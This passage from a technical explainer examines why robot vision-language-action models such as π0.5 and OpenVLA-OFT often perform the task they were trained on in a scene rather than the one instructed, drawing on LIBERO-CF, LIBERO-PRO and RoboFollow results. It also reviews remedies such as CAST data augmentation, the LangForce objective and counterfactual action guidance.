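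The robot learned no new movements from the web. It could move a can to a picture of a celebrity because it already knew how to move cans. It did badly at wiping with a towel, folding a towel and grasping objects by the handle. In a related test on another robot, RT-2 went to the correct object, a pen, but pushed it off the table because its training on that robot had used only blocks. As in BC-Z, the failures were in carrying out the movement rather than in choosing the object.

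Brohan and colleagues also trained a version that writes a short plan before each action. Asked to bring a drink, it wrote "pick 7up can" and then the eight numbers for the action. One network could thus do a little of the planning for which SayCan needed a separate language model, though they report only examples, without success rates.

### The vision-language-action model

Brohan and colleagues called networks of this kind vision-language-action models, or VLAs. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) calls the release of RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, after the language model that first handled many tasks without separate training for each.

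VLAs from 2025 include Google DeepMind's successor to RT-2, described in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), and NVIDIA's GR00T N1. Those from 2026 include π0.7, Gemini Robotics 2 and the open-source LingBot-VLA 2.0 (The News International, *Robbyant unveils LingBot-VLA 2.0*, 2026). Gemini Robotics 2 also returns to SayCan's division of labour. One model works out the steps and a VLA carries them out, according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026).

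### Nobody checks the sentence

In MT-Opt, a success detector compared the result with the task, so a robot that lifted a carrot when its task was to lift a sausage got no reward. Behaviour cloning has no such comparison. People make sure that the demonstrations match their instructions, but the loss only compares the policy's predicted action with the recorded one. The policy doesn't move the robot during this training, so it can't be corrected for lifting the wrong object.

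The instruction therefore affects training only to the extent that it helps predict the recorded action. Suppose a bowl is to the left of the hand and a tray to the right, and every demonstration begins with a 2 cm movement towards one or the other. Let $q$ be the share of demonstrations that go to the tray. A policy that reads the instruction can predict each movement exactly. With the squared penalty of BC-Z, the best a policy can do without reading it is to predict the average movement, which costs

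$$(4\ \text{cm})^2\times q(1-q)$$

on average, since the two possible movements are 4 cm apart. If half the demonstrations go to the tray, the cost is 4 cm², and the hand would stay where it is, because the two movements average to zero. Training strongly discourages this. If only one demonstration in a hundred goes to the tray, the cost falls to 0.16 cm². If none does, the cost is zero, and a policy that always goes to the bowl is as good as one that understands every word. For RT-2, which predicts tokens, the units differ but the pattern is the same. The instruction is worth 1 bit with an even split, 0.08 bits with one exception in a hundred, and nothing with no exceptions.

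Even with an equal split, the policy needs the instruction for only a few of the hundred or more decisions in an attempt. Once the hand is on its way to the bowl, the camera image shows where it is going, and the policy can predict the rest of the attempt from the image alone.

BC-Z had some protection against this. Its tasks were random, so the robot could seldom tell from the objects on the table which task was intended. The operators who corrected the robot also knew the instruction and could step in if the arm went for the wrong object. In SayCan, raters saw the instruction with a video of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success only if two out of three raters agreed that it was one. Of 276,000 attempts the robots made on their own, only about 12,000 passed this and other checks and went into the cloning data.

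RT-2 learned from recorded demonstrations, without any corrections of its own behaviour. Its web data helps it retain what "tray" means, but the robot data determines whether that knowledge affects how the arm moves. If every recording with a particular bowl and tray ends at the bowl, RT-2 can name the tray correctly in a picture without having learned to reach for it. Later tests of vision-language-action models (VLAs), including the LIBERO-CF set, have found that some robots do the trained task whatever the instruction.

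## Robots that do the trained task whatever they are told: the LIBERO-CF tests

A cloned policy that ignores its instruction still appears to follow it if the only task requested in a scene is the one it was trained to do there. Testing whether it follows instructions requires asking for a different task that the robot could also do in that scene. LIBERO-CF is a set of tests built from such requests, which are called counterfactual instructions.

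### What a high LIBERO score measures

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. It has become the most widely used test of VLAs. Researchers usually report results for four groups of ten tasks. In the Spatial group the robot moves a bowl, in the Object group it puts a grocery item in a basket, and in the Long group it does two things in a row. The ten tasks in the Goal group all take place in the same scene. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, and researchers fine-tune a policy on them before testing it.

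*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and success conditions as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little for a person to notice. A policy could therefore score highly without using the instruction.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, checked this by leaving the instruction out. They tested π0, its successor π0.5, and OpenVLA-OFT, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The success rates were:

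| Model | With instruction | Without instruction | Without instruction, Goal group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

π0.5 completed more than half the tasks without being told what they were. It failed in the Goal group because the ten tasks share a scene, so the camera image can't show which task the person wants. A robot that always did the same task there would succeed 10% of the time.

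### Another task in the same scene

LIBERO-CF keeps LIBERO's scenes and adds 50 new tasks. Fifteen involve objects that were only background in the Spatial group, ten target a different object in the Object group's scenes, ten are long tasks with new targets, and fifteen involve objects that never appeared in fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues ran each task 50 times.

The LIBERO-CF tests use two measures. The grounding rate is the share of attempts in which the gripper touches the target object, whether or not the robot finishes the task. The success rate is the share in which the robot finishes the task. Each is calculated for the instructed task ("faithful") and for the task originally trained in that scene ("biased"). An attempt in which the robot touches both objects counts toward both grounding rates, so the two can add up to more than 100%.

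| Model | Touches instructed object | Completes instructed task | Touches trained object | Completes trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

π0.5 nearly always completed the trained task after touching the trained object, but it completed the instructed task less than half the time after touching the instructed object. π0 had depended on its instruction much more than π0.5 did in the first test, but it completed even fewer of the new tasks, so a policy can need an instruction to act at all and still not follow it.

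To test whether the new tasks were simply too difficult, Fang and colleagues removed the originally trained object from the fifteen background-object scenes and repeated the same instructions. Average success for the three models doubled from 20% to 40%, and for π0.5 it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The robots therefore had skills they hadn't used while the familiar object was on the table. Some of the gain may have come from the less crowded table. Lack of skill also explains part of the low scores, since 60% of attempts still failed.

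Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, isolated the choice of object more strictly by changing only the object named in the instruction and keeping the scene, the type of movement and the destination the same. Besides π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, they tested two world-action models, which also learn to predict future camera images. In the Object group's scenes, the four policies went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13.0%. On a real robot, π0.5 completed the task with the original object in 74.2% of trials and with the requested one in 5.8%.

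The networks' internal activity still contained information about the requested object. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this activity, and the classifiers accurately identified which object the instruction named.

### How a familiar scene outweighs an instruction

Fang and colleagues explain the failure using Bayes' rule:

$$P(a\mid o,\ell)=\frac{P(a\mid o)\,P(\ell\mid o,a)}{\sum_{a'}P(a'\mid o)\,P(\ell\mid o,a')}$$

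Here $o$ is the camera image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ an action. The first factor in the numerator is the probability of the action given only the image. The second is how well the instruction fits that action in that scene. Dividing by the sum over all possible actions $a'$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are a bowl and a plate on the table, and fine-tuning in this scene only ever involved the bowl. From the image alone, the policy gives a reach for the bowl a probability of 0.98 and a reach for the plate 0.02. Someone now asks for the plate. Let the second factor be 0.9 for reaching for the plate and 0.05 for reaching for the bowl, so that the instruction favours the plate by 18 to 1. The products are:

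- bowl: $0.98\times0.05=0.049$
- plate: $0.02\times0.9=0.018$

The robot reaches for the bowl with probability $0.049/(0.049+0.018)$, or 73%, because the bowl is 49 times as likely as the plate given the image alone. If the bowl is gone, only the plate is left, which fits the result of the removal test.

A policy could overcome even this imbalance if it learned that people who want the bowl almost never ask for the plate. If it put the probability of such a request at 0.001 instead of 0.05, it would reach for the plate 95% of the time. But fine-tuning doesn't teach it this, because every demonstration in the scene came with the instruction for the bowl. The network doesn't calculate the two factors separately, and Bayes' rule would hold for an obedient policy too. The formula describes the conflict between scene and instruction, while the training data explain why the policy follows the scene.

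Xing and colleagues found the same weakness in much larger datasets. They analysed 27 collections from Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each collection was far less varied than the image datasets used to train vision models, and the collections hardly overlapped. In a simulator, they tested three policies trained on the pool by telling them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the collections. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in a different collection.

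Their formula for the link between viewpoint and task also covers collections that partly overlap. The link is at most

$$1-\frac{C}{C+4-S}$$

where $C$ is again the variety inside the collections and $S$ measures how much they share. For two laboratories with four viewpoints and four tasks each, the link was a third when they had nothing in common. If they share two of the viewpoints and two of the tasks, $S=2$ and the link is at most a fifth. Xing and colleagues also suggest why policies pick up the visual cue first. Scenes from different laboratories look very different, while their instructions are all much alike ("pick up", "put", "open").

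### What the neighbouring benchmarks change

LIBERO-PRO alters the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues report that policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0% in some conditions. With the objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 completed none of the Goal tasks, and π0.5 completed 38% of them.

Some of the other LIBERO-PRO results are unreliable. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) reports that the released code gave the policy the original instruction even when the test had reworded it or changed the task. A robot that obeyed perfectly would therefore have failed the changed-task tests. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the error, which doesn't affect the tests with new positions. With the code corrected, π0.5 completed 53% of the changed tasks in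 the Spatial group, 11% in Object, 21% in Goal and 17% in Long. These results are still poor, since a script given the objects' exact positions completed 90 of 100 changed tasks in the Object group.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a policy that did its usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. But when Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success rate on the original task fell from 98% to 65% in the Object group and from 98% to 12% in the Goal group.

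LIBERO-Plus (Fei and colleagues, 2025) varies the wording, the images and the physical set-up. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus's changed layouts, and it succeeded 85.8% of the time. When LIBERO-PRO swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, π0.5 averaged only 31.7%. A policy can therefore look robust on one benchmark but not on another, depending on whether its usual movement still works. LangGap (Hou and Zhao, 2026), which is closest to LIBERO-CF, also gives other feasible instructions in existing scenes, and it found the same failure.

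### When a word sends the arm to the wrong place

In all these cases, the scene seems to override the instruction. But a word in the instruction can also override what the camera shows by triggering a familiar movement.

*BeTTER*, a benchmark from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), includes a coffee-making task with one object above another. In training, the word "red" went with a downward movement. The experimenters then put the red object on top. GR00T N1.6 took the correct object every time when the instruction said "top" or "bottom", but only 5% of the time when it said "red" or "blue". Picking at random would have given 50%, so the colour words did affect the arm and sent it to the wrong object.

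Zhang and colleagues separated the two errors by recording where the gripper first closed. They used scenes from the Object group and asked for a different object from the one trained there. A policy that follows the scene should close the gripper where the trained task requires. One that has memorized each object's location should close it where the requested object stood in its own training scenes, even though something else is there now. One that looks for the requested object should close the gripper at that object's current location.

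| Model | Place of the scene's trained task | Requested object's place in training | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

π0 therefore responded to the new instruction in nearly every attempt and never took the object it named.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that π0.5 nearly always went for the scene's original object. Part of the difference may come from LIBERO itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Object tasks put the object to be picked up in one of only two places. So for many pairs of objects, a robot that goes to where the requested object was in training will reach the original object instead, and an experimenter would record that it had ignored the instruction. The same would apply to LIBERO-CF's biased scores. These shared places probably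 don't explain the whole difference, because some pairs must have different training places. The two groups may also have used differently fine-tuned versions of π0.5.

In π0.5, the object position learned in training competes with the position shown in the image. The object's name can reach the part of the network that produces actions either directly or by way of the image, where it helps to mark the named object. Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object and then blocked each route in turn. With neither blocked, the gripper closed on the object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference (199 of 200), because the object was in the position the policy had learned.

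The training data is again the cause. If "put the soup in the basket" always goes with the same movement, a policy can learn the movement without learning to find the soup. Chen and colleagues tested this on a real arm with 400 demonstrations per policy. When all 400 showed one layout of the table, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with the object in a new position. When the demonstrations were spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30 of 40.

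### A goal or a stored movement?

Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal after training with a correct signal. A robot that ignores its instruction fits at least part of this definition. The training signal was correct, because people had matched the demonstrations to the instructions, and the robot is often competent. In one of Fang and colleagues' real-robot tests, three identical cups stood in a row, and π0.5 had been trained mostly on picking up the middle one. When it was told to take the left or right cup, it took the middle one in 15 of 20 attempts and never fumbled it.

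Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the robot be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little more training would be enough. Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for four rarely trained tasks, including taking the left cup and putting a cup in a basket. π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations, 8 with one demonstration per task, and 22 with two. Two demonstrations per task is very little training, so by this standard the robot was already close to capable of most of these tasks.

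The other possibility is that the robot replays a stored movement. It would then be a device in Orseau's sense, following a fixed rule without a goal. As long as the trained object is in its usual place, a goal and a stored movement lead to the same behaviour. Experimenters can tell them apart by moving or removing the object.

Some of the results look like replay. When Zhou and colleagues took the salad dressing out of the scene, the arm still went to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object in scenes from the Goal group and left its old place empty. The gripper went to the object in these shares of attempts:

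| Model | Moved less than 20 cm | 20 to 30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |

OpenVLA-OFT behaves much like a recording. π0.5 clearly corrects its movement by sight, at least over short distances.

In that experiment, though, the robot was following the object it was supposed to take. Chen and colleagues tested whether π0.5 would also follow a wrong one. They kept the instruction but put a different object in the requested object's usual place, then shifted this substitute by 10 cm. In all nine attempts, the robot followed the substitute and picked it up. A robot replaying fixed coordinates would have missed it. But π0.5 can't have been pursuing a particular object either, because it took the substitute. If it had a goal, it was something like picking up whatever was near the usual place.

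Fang and colleagues' real-robot tests come closer to showing a goal tied to an object, because they changed the objects' positions at random between trials. Asked for the mustard, π0.5 went for the tape, its main training object, in three of ten attempts and grasped it each time. When it went for the mustard, it succeeded in only three of six attempts. Three attempts at the tape are too few to settle whether the goal is tied to the object. A better test would be to give a counterfactual instruction, move the trained object to the far side of the table, leave its old place empty and see whether the arm goes after the object.

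For now, whether the robot is pursuing an unintended goal depends on the policy. Shah and colleagues propose judging this by behaviour alone. By that standard, π0.5 pursues an unintended goal when it completes the trained task instead of the instructed one, although this "goal" holds only over short distances. OpenVLA-OFT completes the trained task even more often, but it fails when the objects move, so a stored movement explains its behaviour better. When the instruction says "red" and the gripper goes down to a blue object, a rule linking the word to a movement is enough to explain it.

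The distinction affects what data would help. Engineers can counter replay by recording the same instruction with the objects in different places, but this doesn't teach a robot to choose between objects. When the instruction named a new destination, π0.5 wrongly carried out the original placement in 29 of 30 attempts. After Chen and colleagues added mirror images of LIBERO's scenes to the training data, it did so in only 3 of 30. But when the instruction named a different object, it still picked up the bowl, because every instruction in the Spatial group mentions the bowl.

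### Small datasets and simulated tables

Most of these numbers come from policies fine-tuned on the few tasks in one simulator. They are a warning for anyone who adapts a general model to a handful of tasks, but they are weaker evidence about robots trained on many tasks in every scene.

The real-robot tests are also small. For each scene, Fang and colleagues used 20 demonstrations of the main task and at most one of each alternative, and they ran ten trials per instruction. The results also varied a lot between scenes. In a scene with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, where the main task was to pick up the Coke, π0.5 went for the right can in 19 of 20 trials when told to pick up the Sprite or the Fanta.

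## Training a robot to need the instruction: three remedies and the RoboFollow test

If every recording of a scene comes with the same instruction, a policy can ignore it and still do just as well in training. The direct remedy is to record several tasks in every scene, but people have already collected a great deal of robot data without doing so, and collecting it again is expensive. Researchers have therefore tried to get more out of existing data by inventing additional instructions for old recordings, changing the training objective, and correcting the robot's movements while it runs.

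### CAST: adding what the robot could have done

Suppose a wheeled robot is recorded driving down a hallway and turning right towards some tables. The recording shows only the right turn at that corner. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds other actions, such as turning left to a door, without another drive.

A program first cuts each recording wherever the robot's heading changes quickly and uses the robot's movement alone to label each piece with one of six commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop. The navigation recordings had no text, so a vision-language model then looks at images from the whole recording and writes instructions that fit what the robot did. At each cut, the model also proposes an instruction the robot could have followed instead and the matching command. For the hallway, these might be "go to the door on the left" and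 "turn left".

To generate movements for the new instruction, Glossop and colleagues train a simple policy on the six commands. Given the recorded image and the command "turn left", it produces the next eight steps. This policy is unlikely to ignore its command, because the labels come from the movements and so predict them well whatever the camera shows. It has also learned from real drives to avoid obstacles. The eight steps become an alternative ending to the recording, so the same image is now paired with several instructions, each with a different movement. The robot never made the invented turn, so there are no images from it, and training uses only the image from before the turn.

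Glossop and colleagues motivate the method with a bound on how much the instruction $\ell$ adds about the action $a$ once the image $o$ is known:

$$I(a;\ell\mid o)\ \ge\ H(\ell^a\mid o)-H(\ell^a\mid \ell,o)$$

Here $\ell^a$ is the simple command and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. If every recording at some corner shows a right turn, both terms are 0 and so is the bound. If left turns, right turns and going straight are equally common, the first term is $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. The second is still 0 as long as each instruction fits only one command, so the instruction provides at least 1.58 bits of information at that corner. The bound describes the data and doesn't guarantee that a network trained on that data will use the instruction.

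The invented data contains many mistakes. Eleven people judged 440 labels and found about 60% of the descriptions and 70% of the alternatives correct. A typical error was an alternative ending that would probably have led to a collision.

Even so, the added data helped. Glossop and colleagues compared two identical vision-language-action models, one trained with the alternatives (the CAST model) and one with only the descriptions (the ordinary model). They tested each on 27 instructions in a hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials per instruction. They report a gain of 27 percentage points, but their detailed results show a larger one: the CAST model succeeded in 68 of 135 trials (50%) and the ordinary model in 23 (17%). The difference was greatest for instructions such as "move along the white wall", where the CAST model succeeded in 27 of 45 trials and the ordinary model in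 two. On two instructions to pass a pillar on the left or on the right, however, the ordinary model succeeded in all ten trials and the CAST model in only two. Unless the table contains an error, the ordinary model must sometimes have followed its instructions, because a robot that ignored them could hardly have passed on the correct side every time.

The data seems to have mattered more than the size of the network. A smaller network that takes its instructions through FiLM, as BC-Z does, succeeded in 44 trials when trained on the CAST data, nearly twice as many as the ordinary vision-language-action model. When a vision-language model chose among the six commands as the robot drove, the robot succeeded in only 26 trials. That model had to choose based on the current view, whereas the one that wrote the labels could use images from the whole recording.

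For robot arms, Glossop and colleagues generated 500,000 alternatives from 60,000 recordings. If the arm had put corn in a pot and there was also a plate on the table, an alternative might be "put the corn on the plate". With only the necessary objects on the table, the two policies did about equally well (35 and 32 successes in 60 trials). With other objects added, the CAST policy succeeded 32 times and the ordinary one 19 times, a gain of 22 points. (The paper gives the CAST policy a total of 35, and so a gain of 27 points, but its individual results add up to 32.) The gain didn't extend to every task. The CAST policy put a mushroom in a pot in eight of ten trials, while the ordinary policy never did, but the ordinary policy was better at putting it on a plate, with eight successes to four, perhaps because it simply favoured the plate.

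### LangForce: rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) keep the recordings as they are and change the training objective. In a pilot experiment, they trained a policy without instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. On LIBERO, it came within eight percentage points of the model trained with instructions in three of the four groups of tasks. In the Goal group, where ten tasks share a scene, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4%.

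They also trained both versions on two large collections of real recordings. The prediction error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, which Lian and colleagues call comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. The policy without instructions failed almost completely in a simulator whose scenes looked different. They treat this failure as the key evidence for the visual shortcut, but it doesn't show that an ordinary policy ignores the instructions it gets. The RoboCasa result is more informative because it shows that a robot can score almost normally on that benchmark without being told what to do.

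The new objective is to make the following quantity large:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,\ell)}{p(a\mid o)}=\log p(\ell\mid a,o)-\log p(\ell\mid o)$$

The left-hand side measures how much more probable the action is given the image and instruction than given the image alone. The right-hand side expresses the same quantity as how much easier the instruction is to guess once the action is known. Averaged over the data, this quantity is the mutual information between instruction and action, given the image.

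Suppose people ask for the bowl and the plate equally often in a scene. From the image alone, the request for the plate has a probability of 0.5. If the hand moves towards the plate, that probability might rise to 0.95, and the action is worth $\log_2(0.95/0.5)\approx0.93$ bits. A movement that is the same for both requests is worth 0. But if people only ever asked for the bowl in that scene, that request already has a probability of 1, and no action can raise it. The objective can therefore strengthen a link that the recordings already contain between words and movements, but it can't create one in scenes with a single task. Lian and colleagues call collecting ambiguous scenes the fundamental solution and offer LangForce as a way to make better use of existing data.

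Their model, built on a policy called Qwen-GR00T, has 64 extra tokens between the vision-language model and the part that produces movements, which receives only the information at these tokens. In a network of this kind, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The 64 tokens always come after the image, so they can use the instruction as well only if they also come after it. The model learns to predict the recorded action with the 64 tokens either before or after the instruction. When they come before it, the model also learns to predict the instruction better from the image and the 64 tokens together than from the image alone. After training, the robot uses only the order in which the instruction comes first, so it runs no slower.

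This last part of the training follows the formula only loosely. With the first order, the 64 tokens depend only on the image, so strictly speaking they can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't in the image. The results also suggest that other changes account for much of the gain. On four tasks in the SimplerEnv simulator, success rose from 55.2% for Qwen-GR00T to 66.5% for LangForce, but LangForce still reached 61.3% with the instruction-predicting term switched off.

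LangForce raised success on RoboCasa from 47.8% to 52.6%, but this is weak evidence of better instruction-following, since a policy without instructions did nearly as well there as the normal one. Lian and colleagues' test with a real arm is more convincing. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, and LangForce then succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for Qwen-GR00T. When they asked for a red block, a colour absent from the training demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, Qwen-GR00T in 2 and π0.5 in 7.

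### Guidance: exaggerating the effect of the words

Counterfactual action guidance, which Fang and colleagues proposed along with the LIBERO-CF tests, leaves the trained policy unchanged. Each time the robot needs an action, the computer predicts one with the instruction ($a_{\text{cond}}$) and one without it ($a_{\text{uncond}}$). It then combines them:

$$a=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}})$$

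The difference in brackets is the effect of the instruction. With $\omega=1$ the robot behaves as before, and a larger $\omega$ exaggerates the effect.

Suppose the familiar bowl is on the left, the plate is on the right, and someone asks for the plate. Write each movement as centimetres to the right and centimetres forward. Without the instruction, the policy predicts $(-2,\,1)$, towards the bowl. With it, the prediction is $(-0.4,\,1.4)$, which is still to the left. The instruction has shifted the movement by $(1.6,\,0.4)$, but not far enough. With $\omega=1.5$ the result is

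$$(-2,\,1)+1.5\times(1.6,\,0.4)=(0.4,\,1.6)$$

and the hand starts towards the plate. With $\omega=3$ it would be $(2.8,\,2.2)$, a longer step than in either prediction, and Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance does make the robot clumsy. They used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends less on its instruction. If someone asks for the bowl, the two predictions nearly agree and guidance changes little. It also changes nothing if the policy ignores its instruction completely, because the difference is then zero.

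The prediction without an instruction can come from the same policy, with the instruction left out, or from a separate policy trained on images alone. On LIBERO-CF, the results for π0.5 were:

| | Touches instructed object | Completes instructed task | Completes trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Same policy, instruction left out | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Separate vision-only policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

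The separate policy added 15.5 points to the first measure and 8.5 to the second. The largest change is in the last column, so guidance was better at keeping the robot from doing the wrong task than at getting it to finish the right one. The other two policies gained less. On instructed tasks, π0 rose from 9.6% to 10.4% and OpenVLA-OFT from 0.4% to 2.1%.

Engineers usually get both predictions from one image generator by hiding the text at random during training. When Fang and colleagues did this with π0.5, its success rate on the new spatial tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance. The policy had apparently learned to act without instructions because it was trained on examples that lacked them.

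Guidance also helped when combined with extra demonstrations. On the four rarely trained tasks with real cups, π0.5 without guidance succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 attempts after zero, one and two demonstrations per task. With guidance, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30. One demonstration with guidance worked about as well as two without. Guidance increases the calculation time for each batch of 15 steps from about 80 milliseconds to 130, and using a separate vision-only policy roughly doubles the memory needed. Fang and colleagues note that guidance can't create a skill the robot doesn't have.

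### Training where the goals come apart

These remedies are for a policy that has learned from too few situations in which the scene and the instruction point to different tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a theoretical reason to seek out such situations during training. Their adversary picks the situations with the highest regret, which is how far a policy's reward falls short of the best achievable reward. Regret is a better guide than low reward because some tasks are impossible. If a cabinet's middle drawer is locked, no policy can get more than 0 for opening it, so the regret is also 0. An adversary that picked situations by low reward would fill the training with such cabinets, which teach the robot nothing.

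They prove that if training brings a policy's worst-case regret to within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, the policy's average reward will later be within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. This holds for any mix of the situations the adversary could choose from, including one made up entirely of situations that were rare in the original data.

They tested this with three maze games with a simulated mouse. In one, the mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. They varied how often the cheese was elsewhere, from 0.001% to 10% of mazes. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner unless that share was about 10%. The share also had to be about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a third game, where the cheese usually sits on a dish.

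The regret-based methods store the mazes in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward and train on them repeatedly. In the corner game, all of these methods worked when 1% of mazes separated the goals. The strongest method also edits stored mazes to make new ones and calculates the best possible reward exactly. It worked in all three games even when only 1 maze in 100,000 separated the goals.

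Nobody can calculate the best possible reward exactly for a real kitchen. A more practical method uses the highest reward the policy has ever received in that situation, but this estimate can be badly wrong. If a robot has never opened the middle drawer of a new cabinet, its best reward there is 0, so its regret appears to be 0 and the program drops a cabinet it should keep. Something similar happened in the game with keys and chests, where the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret this way. The methods also can't select a situation that never occurs in the data, unless their edits can create it.

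A cloned policy has no reward from which to calculate regret, so engineers can't apply this method directly to most vision-language-action models. They can still design training scenes where a policy that ignores the instruction usually makes the wrong movement.

### RoboFollow: sixteen tasks in one scene

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a simulated benchmark out of such scenes. It has 75 training tasks with 50 demonstrations each, for a robot with two arms and a table of simple blocks, balls and bowls. The tasks share only six starting scenes. Guo and colleagues measure how much a scene leaves open by its scene entropy:

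$$H_{\text{scene}}=\sum_s p(s)\,h(s),\qquad h(s)=\sum_t p(t\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(t\mid s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the share of demonstrations that start from scene $s$, $p(t\mid s)$ is the share of those that show task $t$, and $h(s)$ is the uncertainty about the task in that scene. The result is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the task given only the starting scene. If a scene has $K$ equally common tasks, $h(s)$ is $\log_2K$ bits.

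Four of the six scenes have 16 tasks each, one has 7 and one has 4. This gives

$$\frac{64}{75}\times4+\frac{7}{75}\times2.807+\frac{4}{75}\times2=3.413+0.262+0.107=3.782\ \text{bits}$$

which is about as much uncertainty as a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. For LIBERO, the figures are 0 bits for the Spatial and Object groups, 3.322 for Goal and 0.200 for Long, an average of 0.880.

The tasks fall into four families. They concern where objects are ("the block to the right of the red ball"), what they are like ("the rightmost cube"), how to move them (over one slab but not another, with the long side facing right), and simple logic (negation, order, and "if A, do B, otherwise C"). Guo and colleagues test each family at four levels. For one of the spatial tasks, they look like this:

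| Level | Layout | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | As in training | Pick up the block to the right of the red ball |
| L1 | Red and green balls swapped | The same |
| L2 | As in training | Pick up the block to the left of the red cylinder |
| L3 | Changed | Pick up the block to the right of the green ball |

At L2 the robot should take the same block as at L0, but the combination "left of the red cylinder" is new. The demonstrations contain each of the words and all the movements needed at every level.

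Two scores distinguish misunderstanding an instruction from carrying it out badly. The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place, route or branch of the instruction, and the execution score measures whether it carries out each part. A robot that reaches for the right block and then drops it gets credit for intent but loses some for execution. A fifth of each score is for doing nothing further once the task is finished. A separate completion rate measures the share of tasks finished.

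### High scores that don't carry over

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on all 3,750 demonstrations, seven of them vision-language-action models and two world-action models. π0.5 did best overall. Its intent scores were:

| Tasks | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where objects are | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| What they are like | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| How to move them | 85.0% | 66.9% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
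| Simple logic | 84.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 22.9% |
| Average | 92.1% | 56.0% | 38.5% | 36.1% |

Execution scores were only slightly lower, so most of the loss came from choosing the wrong thing to do. The average completion rate fell from 90% at L0 to 23% at L3.

π0.5 had learned to depend on the instruction. Without one, it completed only 6% of the L0 tasks, compared with more than half of LIBERO's. But it could depend on the instruction without connecting "red ball" to the red ball. In training, the objects in a given starting layout varied in position by only 1 to 2 cm, so in most scenes each instruction always went with nearly the same movement. A policy could therefore use the sentence as a label for one of sixteen movements, much as MT-Opt used its task numbers. RoboFollow's training data removes the shortcut from scene to task but leaves the shortcut from sentence to movement that Zhang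 and colleagues found in LIBERO.

The L1 results for the spatial tasks fit this explanation. After the balls changed places, six of the nine models had an intent score of exactly 0, including OpenVLA-OFT, which had barely learned the original tasks. π0's score fell from 98.2% to 0. A robot that picked blocks at random would sometimes have been right, so these models must have been consistently wrong, as they would be if they reached for the old place.

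Models had as much trouble with new wording as with new layouts. In the tasks about how to move an object, one L2 instruction replaces "long side facing right" with "short side facing front", which describes the same position. It also specifies the slab to pass over instead of the slab to avoid, which describes the same route. Yet no model completed more than 2% of the L2 tasks in this family.

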